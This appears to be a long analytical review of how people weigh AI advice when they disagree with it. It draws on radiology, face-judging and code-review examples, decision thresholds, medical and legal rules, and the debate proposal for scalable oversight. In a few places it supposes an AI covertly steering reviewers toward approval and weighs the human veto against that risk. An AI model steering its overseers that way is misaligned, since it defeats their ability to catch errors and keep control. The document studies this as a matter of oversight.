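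Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal decision-maker in the main analysis knew more about each question than any real person could, which exaggerates the loss, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a less demanding ideal.

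### Aversion, appreciation and a disappointing average

Earlier research mostly asked whether people like taking advice from algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is better than the alternative. Biswas and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a few visible errors can reduce trust more than Bayesian updating would justify. Logg, Minson and Moore later described algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

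Both findings can be true, since people may start with high expectations of algorithms and then judge their errors harshly. But neither shows whether people give an algorithm's advice the weight it deserves, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give both too little weight.

According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The paper also cites a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance. These results are compatible. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its help raises a reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 88%, she has improved, but she would have done better by always following it.

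An average over so many tasks doesn't show what people did wrong. More recent experiments measure people's beliefs before and after they see the AI's verdict, so researchers can compare the actual change with the correct change under probability theory.

### An experiment with radiologists

The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, who ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from the records of 324 past patients, and reported how likely each abnormality was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four conditions:

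| | Without AI predictions | With AI predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| With clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The AI received only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality, with no explanation. Before they started, the radiologists read how its accuracy compared with that of other radiologists and looked at fifty examples of its output.

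Most of the radiologists read different patients in each condition. One group of 33 read the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. Another group of 35 read each patient first without the AI and then with it. In these two groups, Agarwal and colleagues could see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

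Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the "correct" answer came from averaging the opinions of five experienced chest specialists. Like any standard based on expert judgment, it could be wrong. The specialists also saw the clinical history, which probably favoured radiologists who had it too. But the results held up when the researchers graded the answers in other ways, such as counting only the cases on which the specialists were clear.

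The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with an abnormality above those without one, a standard measure of accuracy. Someone who combined its predictions perfectly with a typical radiologist's would have done better than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

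Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't hurt an ideal reasoner on average, because she can always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions badly. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since they spent 4% longer on each case when they saw the predictions, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

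### Two mistakes in updating

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' estimates:

log of final odds = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

Here b is the weight a radiologist gives the AI's evidence, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and d is the weight she gives her own opinion. A perfect reasoner would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added to her own. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own opinion nearly its full weight but the AI's evidence only about a quarter of what it deserved. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, which is a form of dismissal. If the code reviewer used the same weights when the AI reported a flaw, her credence would rise from 0.2 to 0.39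 instead of 0.83.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both rested on the same X-ray. Economists call this correlation neglect, and it can push someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist puts the probability at 40% for a particular patient, and the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's prediction is evidence for the abnormality, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But the AI probably arrived at 30% because of a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If the AI reads X-rays better than she does, its lower figure should usually bring her estimate down. She instead raises it to 50% if she ignores the overlap and uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

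The radiologists did much the same. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. In about 22% of all assessments, someone who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction, and the AI's predictions increased the radiologists' error by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, such a person would move in the right direction without going too far, and the predictions reduced the radiologists' error by nearly 0.10.

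Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who gives good evidence a quarter of its weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists were reluctant to lower an estimate, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis.

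The equation describes the radiologists as a group, but individuals varied a good deal. About 48% improved with the AI's help, and neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones would.

### When double counting makes advice harmful

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a person's information must overlap with an AI's for the AI's advice to do more harm than good. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity by averaging clues, and the person already has some of the AI's clues. She knows how accurate each estimate is but treats the two as independent, so she counts the shared clues twice.

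Suppose the reviewer is estimating how many customer records a flaw exposes. Her general knowledge is worth ten clues, and reading the code gives her ten more. She already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that general knowledge alone gives an error of 100.

| AI's clues | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Reviewer with AI, double counting | Reviewer with AI, allowing for overlap |
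| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (2 shared) | 50 | 77 | 51 | 49 |
| 9 (6 shared) | 50 | 53 | 49 | 46 |
| 12 (8 shared) | 50 | 45 | 47 | 44 |

With the weak AI, she does slightly worse than she would alone. With the middling AI, she does better than either would alone. With the strong AI, she does better than she would alone but worse than the AI, so the company would do better using the AI alone. If she allowed for the overlap, she would do better in every row than either she or the AI does alone.

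Amin and colleagues prove that when the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, its advice always helps her. When the shared fraction λ is more than half, the advice helps only if the AI has more than

(2λ − 1) × (clues in her general knowledge + clues from her own reading)

In the example, this is one-third of 20, or about 6.7 clues. They also show that when the overlap is high enough, here more than three-quarters, combining the two is never the best option, so the company should use whichever is better alone.

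They conclude that as AI systems improve, people who keep double counting will eventually make every such system worse. This assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves, but it would change if the AI gained new kinds of evidence or if the reviewer began to concentrate on things the AI can't see.

The two mistakes can partly cancel out. If the reviewer in the first row gave the AI's clues half their proper weight, her error would fall from 51 to 49. Training that only taught her to trust the AI more could therefore make her less accurate.

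### Do people make the same mistakes on other tasks?

People with no special expertise underweight AI verdicts, like radiologists, who have strong opinions about X-rays and may resent a machine that challenges them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. After they gave an estimate, an AI reported whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise it. The participants didn't know what produced the AI's verdicts, which is the "data-generating process" (DGP) in the title.

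The AI was right 76% of the time, which made it more accurate than 98% of the participants. Participants were right 62% of the time before they saw its verdict and 66% afterwards. The table shows how much they changed their judgments when it contradicted them. The last column shows what their judgments would be if they had multiplied their odds by the likelihood ratio that matches the AI's record, assuming its mistakes were independent of theirs.

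| Credence in "over 21" | AI's verdict | Average credence afterwards | Credence by the odds rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| About 0.45 | Over 21 | About 0.53 | 0.69 |
| About 0.55 | Under 21 | About 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

People who were unsure changed their credences much less than the rule recommends, and people who were nearly certain changed theirs more. The large changes may well have been sensible, because many participants were probably overconfident. They gave credences of 96% to 100% more often than credences in any other range of that width, yet they were right only 62% of the time overall. The small changes are harder to justify, because someone with a credence of 45% hardly has an opinion to defend.

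Participants also made little use of the AI's agreement. When the AI reported "over 21" to people who already put the probability above about 62%, they barely changed their estimates on average. Under the odds rule, someone at 65% should have moved to 84%, or to somewhere between the two if her mistakes overlapped with the AI's.

In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants worked on three tasks with one simulated AI and saw the correct answer after every trial, which made the AI's accuracy easier to learn. They still changed their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as they should have under Bayesian updating. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right half the time and gives that expectation the weight of eight cases. If the AI then gets nine out of ten right, her estimate should rise from 0.5 to 0.72. If she updates half as much as she should, it rises to about 0.61.

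Whether participants let the AI answer for them depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was. Among participants who thought it equally accurate, those with more confidence in themselves handed over fewer questions. Participants who trusted automation more also gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy before seeing it answer anything, by about eight points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

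All these people saw only the AI's verdicts or probabilities, without its reasoning. When an AI argues for its answer, people can defer to it too much instead. In the persuasion experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants changed their minds about four times in five, whether or not the AI was right.

Mishra and colleagues tested giving people separate AI verdicts for different kinds of evidence, which falls between giving a bare verdict and giving an argument. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave everyone an overall verdict. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, some saw explanations, and some saw both. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed.

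| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled it when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The fuller display made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, but they would have reached 75% by following it every time. Across all conditions, they overruled correct verdicts more than twice as often as incorrect ones.

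The extra verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. It would be unfair to call this irrational, because agreement between separate sources is usually evidence, and the researchers had deliberately made it uninformative here. The figures don't measure reliance as Guo and colleagues define it. Participants didn't record an opinion before they saw the AI's, so someone who "followed" the AI may already have agreed with it.

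### Which remedies reduce both errors?

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They counted seven studies in which an intervention had a positive effect, five with a negative effect, and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so there is little evidence on professionals.

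Any remedy that makes people more sceptical should be judged against how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. Suppose it is right in 83% of those cases, and a warning makes a reviewer overrule it in ten more of them, chosen more or less at random. She will avoid about two mistakes and make about eight new ones. A study that counted only the wrong answers she accepted would miss the new mistakes, so the warning would appear to have worked.

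**Recording one's own judgement first** is supposed to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with people predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. According to Guo and colleagues, the study found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction straight away. The participants who judged faces always answered first but still updated too little when they were unsure. Answering first might even make people more likely to dismiss the AI, by giving them a position to defend. The reviewer should still answer first, because without her independent verdicts nobody can work out how often she is right when the AI contradicts her.

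Some interfaces force people to reflect before they can accept advice, for instance by delaying it. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. It is an improvement only if people continue to accept good advice, and a delay alone doesn't ensure that. The car buyers had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds and still rejected many correct verdicts.

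**Accuracy information.** Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right, both overall and for each age group. These participants updated in much the same way as the others and were no more accurate. The radiologists also knew how well their AI performed but still underweighted it. However, when Lai and Tan had people try to spot fake hotel reviews, those who saw the AI's accuracy beside its verdict did better than those who saw other kinds of explanation. Guo and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to better discrimination, which is surprising because a single accuracy figure is the same for every review. The AI was so much better than the participants that following it every time was close to the best anyone could do. The study therefore shows that accuracy information can reduce dismissal of a strong AI, but not whether people would still catch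 the errors of a weaker one.

**Outcome feedback** can in principle reduce both errors, because it raises trust in a good system and lowers trust in a bad one. Biswas and colleagues found that it does both, but slowly. An overseer could compensate by calculating the AI's record instead of relying on her impression of it. The software could display a running count of past disagreements and who turned out to be right, sorted by topic. From an overall count, she could learn only how often to follow the AI, not when. A more serious limitation is that many overseers rarely learn the right answer, or learn it months later.

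**Confidence displays.** The radiologists always saw the AI's probabilities, so their experiment can't show whether people do better with confidence figures than without them. Even with these figures, the radiologists did worse in the cases where the AI was uncertain. A hospital could prevent that harm by hiding the uncertain predictions. But when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, so showing them those predictions wasn't the best use of the AI either.

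**More detailed advice.** The separate verdicts on used cars reduced dismissal by increasing automation bias. Explanations also made people more willing to follow correct advice. Explanations didn't measurably reduce the number of wrong verdicts people overruled, but they didn't help people identify wrong verdicts either. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability.

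None of these remedies directly addresses double counting. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows. In code review, the reviewer could write down her reasons first, and the AI could then mark which parts of its report rest on the same lines of code as her reasons and which rest on something she hadn't mentioned. This seems promising and would give her another reason to record her judgement first, but it needs testing.

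### Giving each case to one party

An organisation can stop asking people to combine two opinions if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing an abnormality.

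For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, it becomes worth involving radiologists in about half of the cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. If radiologists reasoned ideally, it would be worth involving them in many more cases and showing them the prediction. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision. With real radiologists, the most accurate division of cases would cause less harm than having a radiologist read all of them unaided, and it would save about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

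*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol. Rajpurkar says radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He and Topol suggest three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the clinical background before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan before the AI drafts the report. Both avoid contradictions by giving each party a different job. In the third, the hospital divides the cases among the AI, the radiologist and the two together. For example, an AI might clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist.

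Dividing cases between people and the AI reduces both automation bias and dismissal, since nobody has to weigh one verdict against the other. The evidence for this is still indirect, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated their results from separate readings, one abnormality at a time, and didn't test the division in a hospital. Radiologists might read scans differently if they knew the AI had already taken the easy ones. The AI in the experiment also dates from 2019, and the best division of cases would differ for a more accurate system.

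A software company could try the same approach by letting the AI decide on routine memory handling, where it is strong, and having the reviewer judge cryptographic code without seeing the AI's verdict. But the company would have to know in advance which kinds of change each judges better, and that requires a record of both judging the same changes. It would also lose whatever the reviewer might have noticed in the cases only the AI sees, such as a setting nobody told the AI about, and no one would catch the AI if it were steering the outcome in those cases.

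## If the AI is probably right, should the overseer do what it says?

The overseer shouldn't always follow the AI, because the best decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on which verdict is more likely to be true. A reviewer can reasonably hold back a change that is probably safe, as the AI says, or act on a warning that is probably a false alarm.

### Deriving the threshold

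Suppose that releasing a flawed change costs the company 10 and holding back a safe one costs 1, while correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the reviewer's credence in a flaw once she has taken the AI's verdict into account. Her expected costs are

release: 10p

hold: 1 − p

Holding is cheaper when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. For any two costs, the threshold is

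cost of a wrongful hold ÷ (cost of a wrongful hold + cost of a wrongful release)

The table applies this to the earlier examples with independent mistakes.

| Share of changes with flaws | Contradiction | Credence in a flaw | Cost of releasing | Cost of holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | AI finds no flaw, reviewer reports one | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Half | AI reports a flaw, reviewer finds none | 0.83 | 8.26 | 0.17 |
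| One in ten | AI finds no flaw, reviewer reports one | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| One in ten | AI reports a flaw, reviewer finds none | 0.35 | 3.45 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the AI is right with probability 0.83, but the reviewer should still hold the change. In the last row, the AI is probably wrong, but she should still follow its recommendation to hold the change. She should release the change only in the third row, where her own suspicion is almost certainly mistaken.

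Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Suppose the physician weighs the AI's warning and still puts the chance of a heart problem at only 20%. If sending a heart patient home is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the physician should admit whenever that chance is above 1/51, or about 2%. The physician should therefore admit this patient while still thinking the AI is probably wrong.

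The threshold can also make part of the disagreement irrelevant. If the reviewer can't decide whether her credence in a flaw should be 0.35 or 0.83, she doesn't need to, because she should hold the change either way.

### What is a check worth?

A decisive check, such as a specialist's attempt to exploit the suspected flaw, removes the risk of a wrong decision, so its value is the expected loss from the choice the reviewer would otherwise make. When the AI clears a change that she suspects, and half of all changes are flawed, she would otherwise hold it, at an expected loss of 0.83. A decisive check is then worth running if the loss from running it is less than 0.83. When the AI reports the flaw and she sees none, the same check is worth only 0.17.

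A check is most valuable at the threshold, where it saves 0.91. At a credence of 0.5 it saves only 0.5, because she already has good reason to hold. So she should use her limited checks on the cases where she is most torn about what to do, which aren't always the ones where she is least sure of the truth.

Most checks are fallible. Suppose she can ask a colleague who is also right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of hers and the AI's. In the first row of the table, his view could change her decision, because if he finds no flaw, her credence falls from 0.17 to 0.05 and she can release. Asking him lowers her expected loss from 0.83 to 0.51, so it is worth up to 0.31. In the second row, his finding no flaw would lower her credence only from 0.83 to 0.54. She would hold whatever he thought, so asking him would not lower her expected loss.

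The costs also depend on whether she can undo the decision. If the company can release a change to a few customers and withdraw it if problems appear, a wrongful release might cost 2 instead of 10. That raises the threshold to one-third, so she should release the change in the first row. Holding is usually easy to undo, since she can release the change tomorrow. But if the change fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, a day's delay may do permanent damage, as it may when a doctor waits while a patient gets worse.

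### Three rules from medicine

The medical proposals to defer, overrule or call a second doctor each suit some of these situations better than others.

The case for deferring assumes an AI that has all the relevant evidence and judges it better than the doctor does. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, compare the doctor with a general practitioner who can't interpret a scan and adopts an expert's reading. They argue that if the AI outperforms the expert in the same ways that the expert outperforms the general practitioner, the expert should follow the AI. They cite a study in which a program correctly distinguished radiation damage from a returning brain tumour in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists were correct in 7 and 8.

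Fifteen cases are too few to establish much. Bjerring and Busch also note that in a comparison on eye diseases, the gap between the AI and clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians had patients' histories and notes. They allow that a doctor might be excused from the duty to defer by practical know-how that nobody can encode in a machine, or by a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care.

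Pozzi and colleagues discuss a milder argument by Grote and Berens, who consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think deferring seems reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Deferring helps a doctor who is less accurate than those experts, but the algorithm may also have learned their mistakes. A doctor who adopts the algorithm's diagnosis still has to decide whether the remaining doubt justifies another test.

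The power to overrule is most valuable when the doctor knows something the AI doesn't. Pozzi and colleagues grant that it can also catch AI errors, speed up decisions and make responsibility clear. But they object that guidelines tell people to overrule the AI "when necessary" without specifying when that is, so someone who simply dislikes algorithms could override a reliable one. They cite a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where someone overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

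The threshold makes the rule less vague. If a safety system reports that a ride's track is blocked, restarting the ride wrongly could kill people, while waiting unnecessarily would only annoy the people in line. An operator who is 99% sure of a false alarm should still go and look. The operator needs much less evidence to stop a ride that the system reports is safe. A company could similarly let any reviewer hold a change that the AI has cleared, but require a check before anyone releases one that it has flagged.

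Kempt and Nagel (2022) make the third proposal, the second-opinion rule, in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, where they call it the "rule of disagreement". If the AI agrees with the physician, she can go ahead, which saves a colleague's time. Breast cancer screening in Germany already works similarly, with a second expert automatically checking the first one's reading.

Kempt and Nagel's argument is about responsibility. Two physicians can settle a dispute by exchanging reasons and can share responsibility for the result, but a diagnostic AI can do neither. They imagine a physician who consults a colleague with a precise track record. The colleague disagrees with her diagnosis, then dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she shouldn't simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it.

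This argument is persuasive about who must answer to the patient, but not about what to believe. The colleague's death doesn't make his diagnosis less likely to be correct. Part of the argument is also outdated, since a language model can respond to objections, though it still can't bear responsibility.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement also needs justifying. A doctor and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. Jongsma and Sand conclude that a consistent version of the rule would require a second physician in every case, which would make diagnosis slower than it was without the AI.

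This objection is more serious the more the two parties' mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are independent and half of all changes are flawed, a change that both the reviewer and the AI clear has a 1.3% chance of a flaw. A colleague's suspicion would raise that only to 5%, still below the threshold for holding the change, so there is no point in asking him. In the earlier example with overlapping mistakes, the chance of a flaw is 4.8%, and his suspicion would raise it to 17%, which is enough to hold the change, so that agreement deserves a second look.

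The rule also requires some second opinions that are useless or harmful. When the AI reports a flaw and the reviewer doesn't, the chance of a flaw is still 54% after a colleague also sees none. If the two humans then outvote the AI, the company releases the change at an expected loss of 5.4, compared with 0.46 for holding it. Kempt and Nagel concede that a physician could also evade the rule by looking at the machine's diagnosis and changing her own to match, though they think technical safeguards or professional ethics could prevent this.

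*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes another option, pooling the doctor's and the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and using the result to decide what to investigate first. It suggests adding the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them, which amounts to averaging and so has the faults of linear pooling. But the general approach is sound, because a doctor needs probabilities, not just a decision about who is right, to compare the downsides of acting and waiting.

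### When the disagreement is about goals

All three medical rules work less well when the parties want different things. In the earlier case of the small lung clot, both recommendations are cautious. The AI's full dose of blood thinners guards against the clot, while the physician's monitoring without drugs guards against bleeding.

They could disagree this way even if they accepted the same facts. Suppose both expect the full dose to cut the chance of a dangerous clot from 5% to 1% and to raise the chance of a serious bleed from 2% to 8% (the numbers are invented). Treating a hundred such patients would prevent four dangerous clots and cause six serious bleeds. That is worthwhile only if a clot is more than one and a half times as bad as a bleed. If the AI's recommendation is based on a clot being three times as bad, and the patient considers them equally bad, neither the AI nor the patient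 has made a factual mistake.

Pozzi and colleagues object that all three rules assume someone must resolve the disagreement by finding out which party is the authority. In this case, neither party needs to be wrong. Consulting a second physician would delay treatment that works only if it starts promptly, and that physician might recommend yet another treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug. Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty, which might lead the first physician to repeat a test, ask the patient more questions or change the dose. She might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither party had first proposed.

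A short course could be the right choice if it does tolerably well whether or not the clot is dangerous. But falling between the two recommendations doesn't make it a good treatment, since it might cause a bleed without preventing a clot. Pozzi and colleagues also conclude that medicine shouldn't have one standard procedure for these disagreements. They are right that no single party should always win, but the physician has to decide tonight, and monitoring without drugs is also a decision. Without a procedure, she has as much unguided discretion as the overruling rule gave her.

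She can at least ask the AI for the chances of a clot and a bleed, and ask the patient how bad each would be. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* found that 82.5% of students thought the physician's judgement should prevail when the physician and an accurate algorithm disagreed about treatment. Only 8.4% favoured the algorithm, and 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. The students' preference for the physician is easier to defend if the disagreement is about goals, but then the patient seems to have a better claim to decide than the physician.

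### Does accuracy earn deference on values?

An AI's record on questions about blood clots and code is little evidence that it weighs harms well, because testers scored it on questions with known answers. The record does support deferring to it on factual questions that bear on values. For example, an AI might accurately predict that most patients who refuse a particular drug later regret it, and that could reasonably change a patient's mind.

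An AI can also offer moral arguments. Suppose it recommends rating the harm of a wrongful release at 50 instead of 10, because the program stores the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. If the reviewer had overlooked those people, she should probably raise the figure. She wouldn't be deferring to the AI, because she would be responding to a reason she can assess herself.

The overseer's choice is harder if the AI recommends 50 and she can't see why. Someone who thinks that moral questions have correct answers might expect a sufficiently capable system to find them more often than people do. The AI's recommendation would then be some evidence for 50, but she has no obvious way to tell whether the AI is a better moral judge or just has different priorities. She would judge its reliability by her own moral views, as Ann and Beth judge each other's in Elga's example.

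Even a proven moral expert wouldn't automatically have the right to decide. A patient may refuse a drug because it is her body, even if she isn't the best judge of what is good for her. Similarly, the company's owners and customers are harmed by delays and leaks, which gives them a claim to decide how to trade one off against the other, whether or not they would judge better than the AI.

### Who answers for the decision?

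The law mostly gives overseers the power to reject an AI's output, without specifying when they should use it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This requirement doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices.

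Courts may have to decide much sooner whether a doctor was negligent. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains that English law punishes a doctor for making an unreasonable choice, not merely a wrong one. Under a test from 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A 1997 case added that this opinion must stand up to logic.

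Doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow an AI, however accurate it is. Berz argues that one should arise only if three conditions hold:

- The use of the system is lawful.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation.

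A doctor who then went against the AI's advice would have to give a reason beyond unease, such as that her patient was unlike those the developers tested it on. She could also be negligent in following the AI, for instance if she used it outside its intended scope or ignored clinical signs that contradicted it.

Berz resists a broader duty mainly because an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. That is a good reason to ask for better records, but a weaker reason to favour the doctor, whose own record is usually shorter than the AI's. Berz makes a stronger point in warning that an AI with a better average may do worse for small groups, such as patients with rare conditions. A doctor who knows of such a weakness may also have to tell affected patients about it.

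Fear of blame can lead overseers to depart from the threshold. Some clinicians see disagreeing with an AI as dangerous because they would struggle to justify the decision if the patient came to harm. They may choose a treatment they think is slightly worse because agreeing with the AI seems to protect them. Suppose the reviewer's employer blames her five times as much for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it, whatever the damage. To minimise blame, she should follow the AI unless she is more than five-sixths sure it is wrong. She would therefore release a change the AI had cleared even if she thought it had an 80% chance of containing a flaw.

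An employer that blamed her for every mistake she made by following the AI would create the opposite problem. The remedy in both cases is to judge her decision by what she knew at the time, so she needs to record the AI's verdict, her own and the reasons for her choice. Berz notes that missing records can count against a defendant in English courts. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

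### What does human authority cost?

Giving people the final say has benefits that don't depend on their being more accurate than the AI. It keeps someone answerable for the result, lets the people affected set the goals, and allows someone to stop an AI that is steering them. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above finishing a task. A rule like this determines what the AI should do when a person forbids something. It doesn't imply that the person was right, and she can still take the AI's advice most of the time.

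The cost of human authority depends on how people use it. The table shows the total cost of mistakes per thousand changes under three policies, using the same accuracies and costs as before and again assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Policy | Half of changes flawed | One in ten flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer decides and ignores the AI | 1,100 | 380 |
| The AI decides | 275 | 95 |
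| The company holds a change if either reports a flaw | 170 | 226 |

A reviewer who always backs her own verdict costs the company about four times as much as the AI would alone. But letting her hold changes that the AI has cleared cuts the total cost from 275 to 170 when flaws are common, even though she is a much worse judge than the AI. When flaws are rare, holding every cleared change she suspects raises the total from 95 to 226, because she holds back so many safe changes.

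She could avoid that extra loss without giving up her authority by holding a change only when her credence that it is flawed is above the threshold. In the example with rare flaws, she would then nearly always accept the AI's clearance. But if the loss from a wrongful release were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and she would be right to hold every change she suspected.

Distrust of the AI can also justify using the veto. If flaws are rare and the original costs apply, the reviewer should hold every change she suspects when she thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the AI is steering towards approval and clears everything. Below that threshold, the veto prevents too few bad releases to justify the delays, if the company considers only the cost of mistakes. The company might still accept some unnecessary holds to keep its reviewers practised at stopping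 the AI.

Real people are unlikely to use their authority this precisely. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An organisation that gives such people the final say should expect more mistakes than a perfectly rational overseer would make. It can estimate how many more by comparing past overrides with what turned out to be true.

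## Do debate and similar methods help an overseer who starts out wrong?

Overseers who disagree with an AI often can't tell when to keep their own answer. Researchers in scalable oversight have designed methods to help. The best known is debate, in which a second AI argues against the first. In experiments, debate has mostly helped people who start with the right answer to keep it, and has helped less when they start with the wrong one.

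### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one AI argues that a change is safe because the program checks the length of every message, when in fact it doesn't. Its opponent only has to name one place where the check is missing. The reviewer might need a week to read the whole program, but she can look at that one place in a minute.

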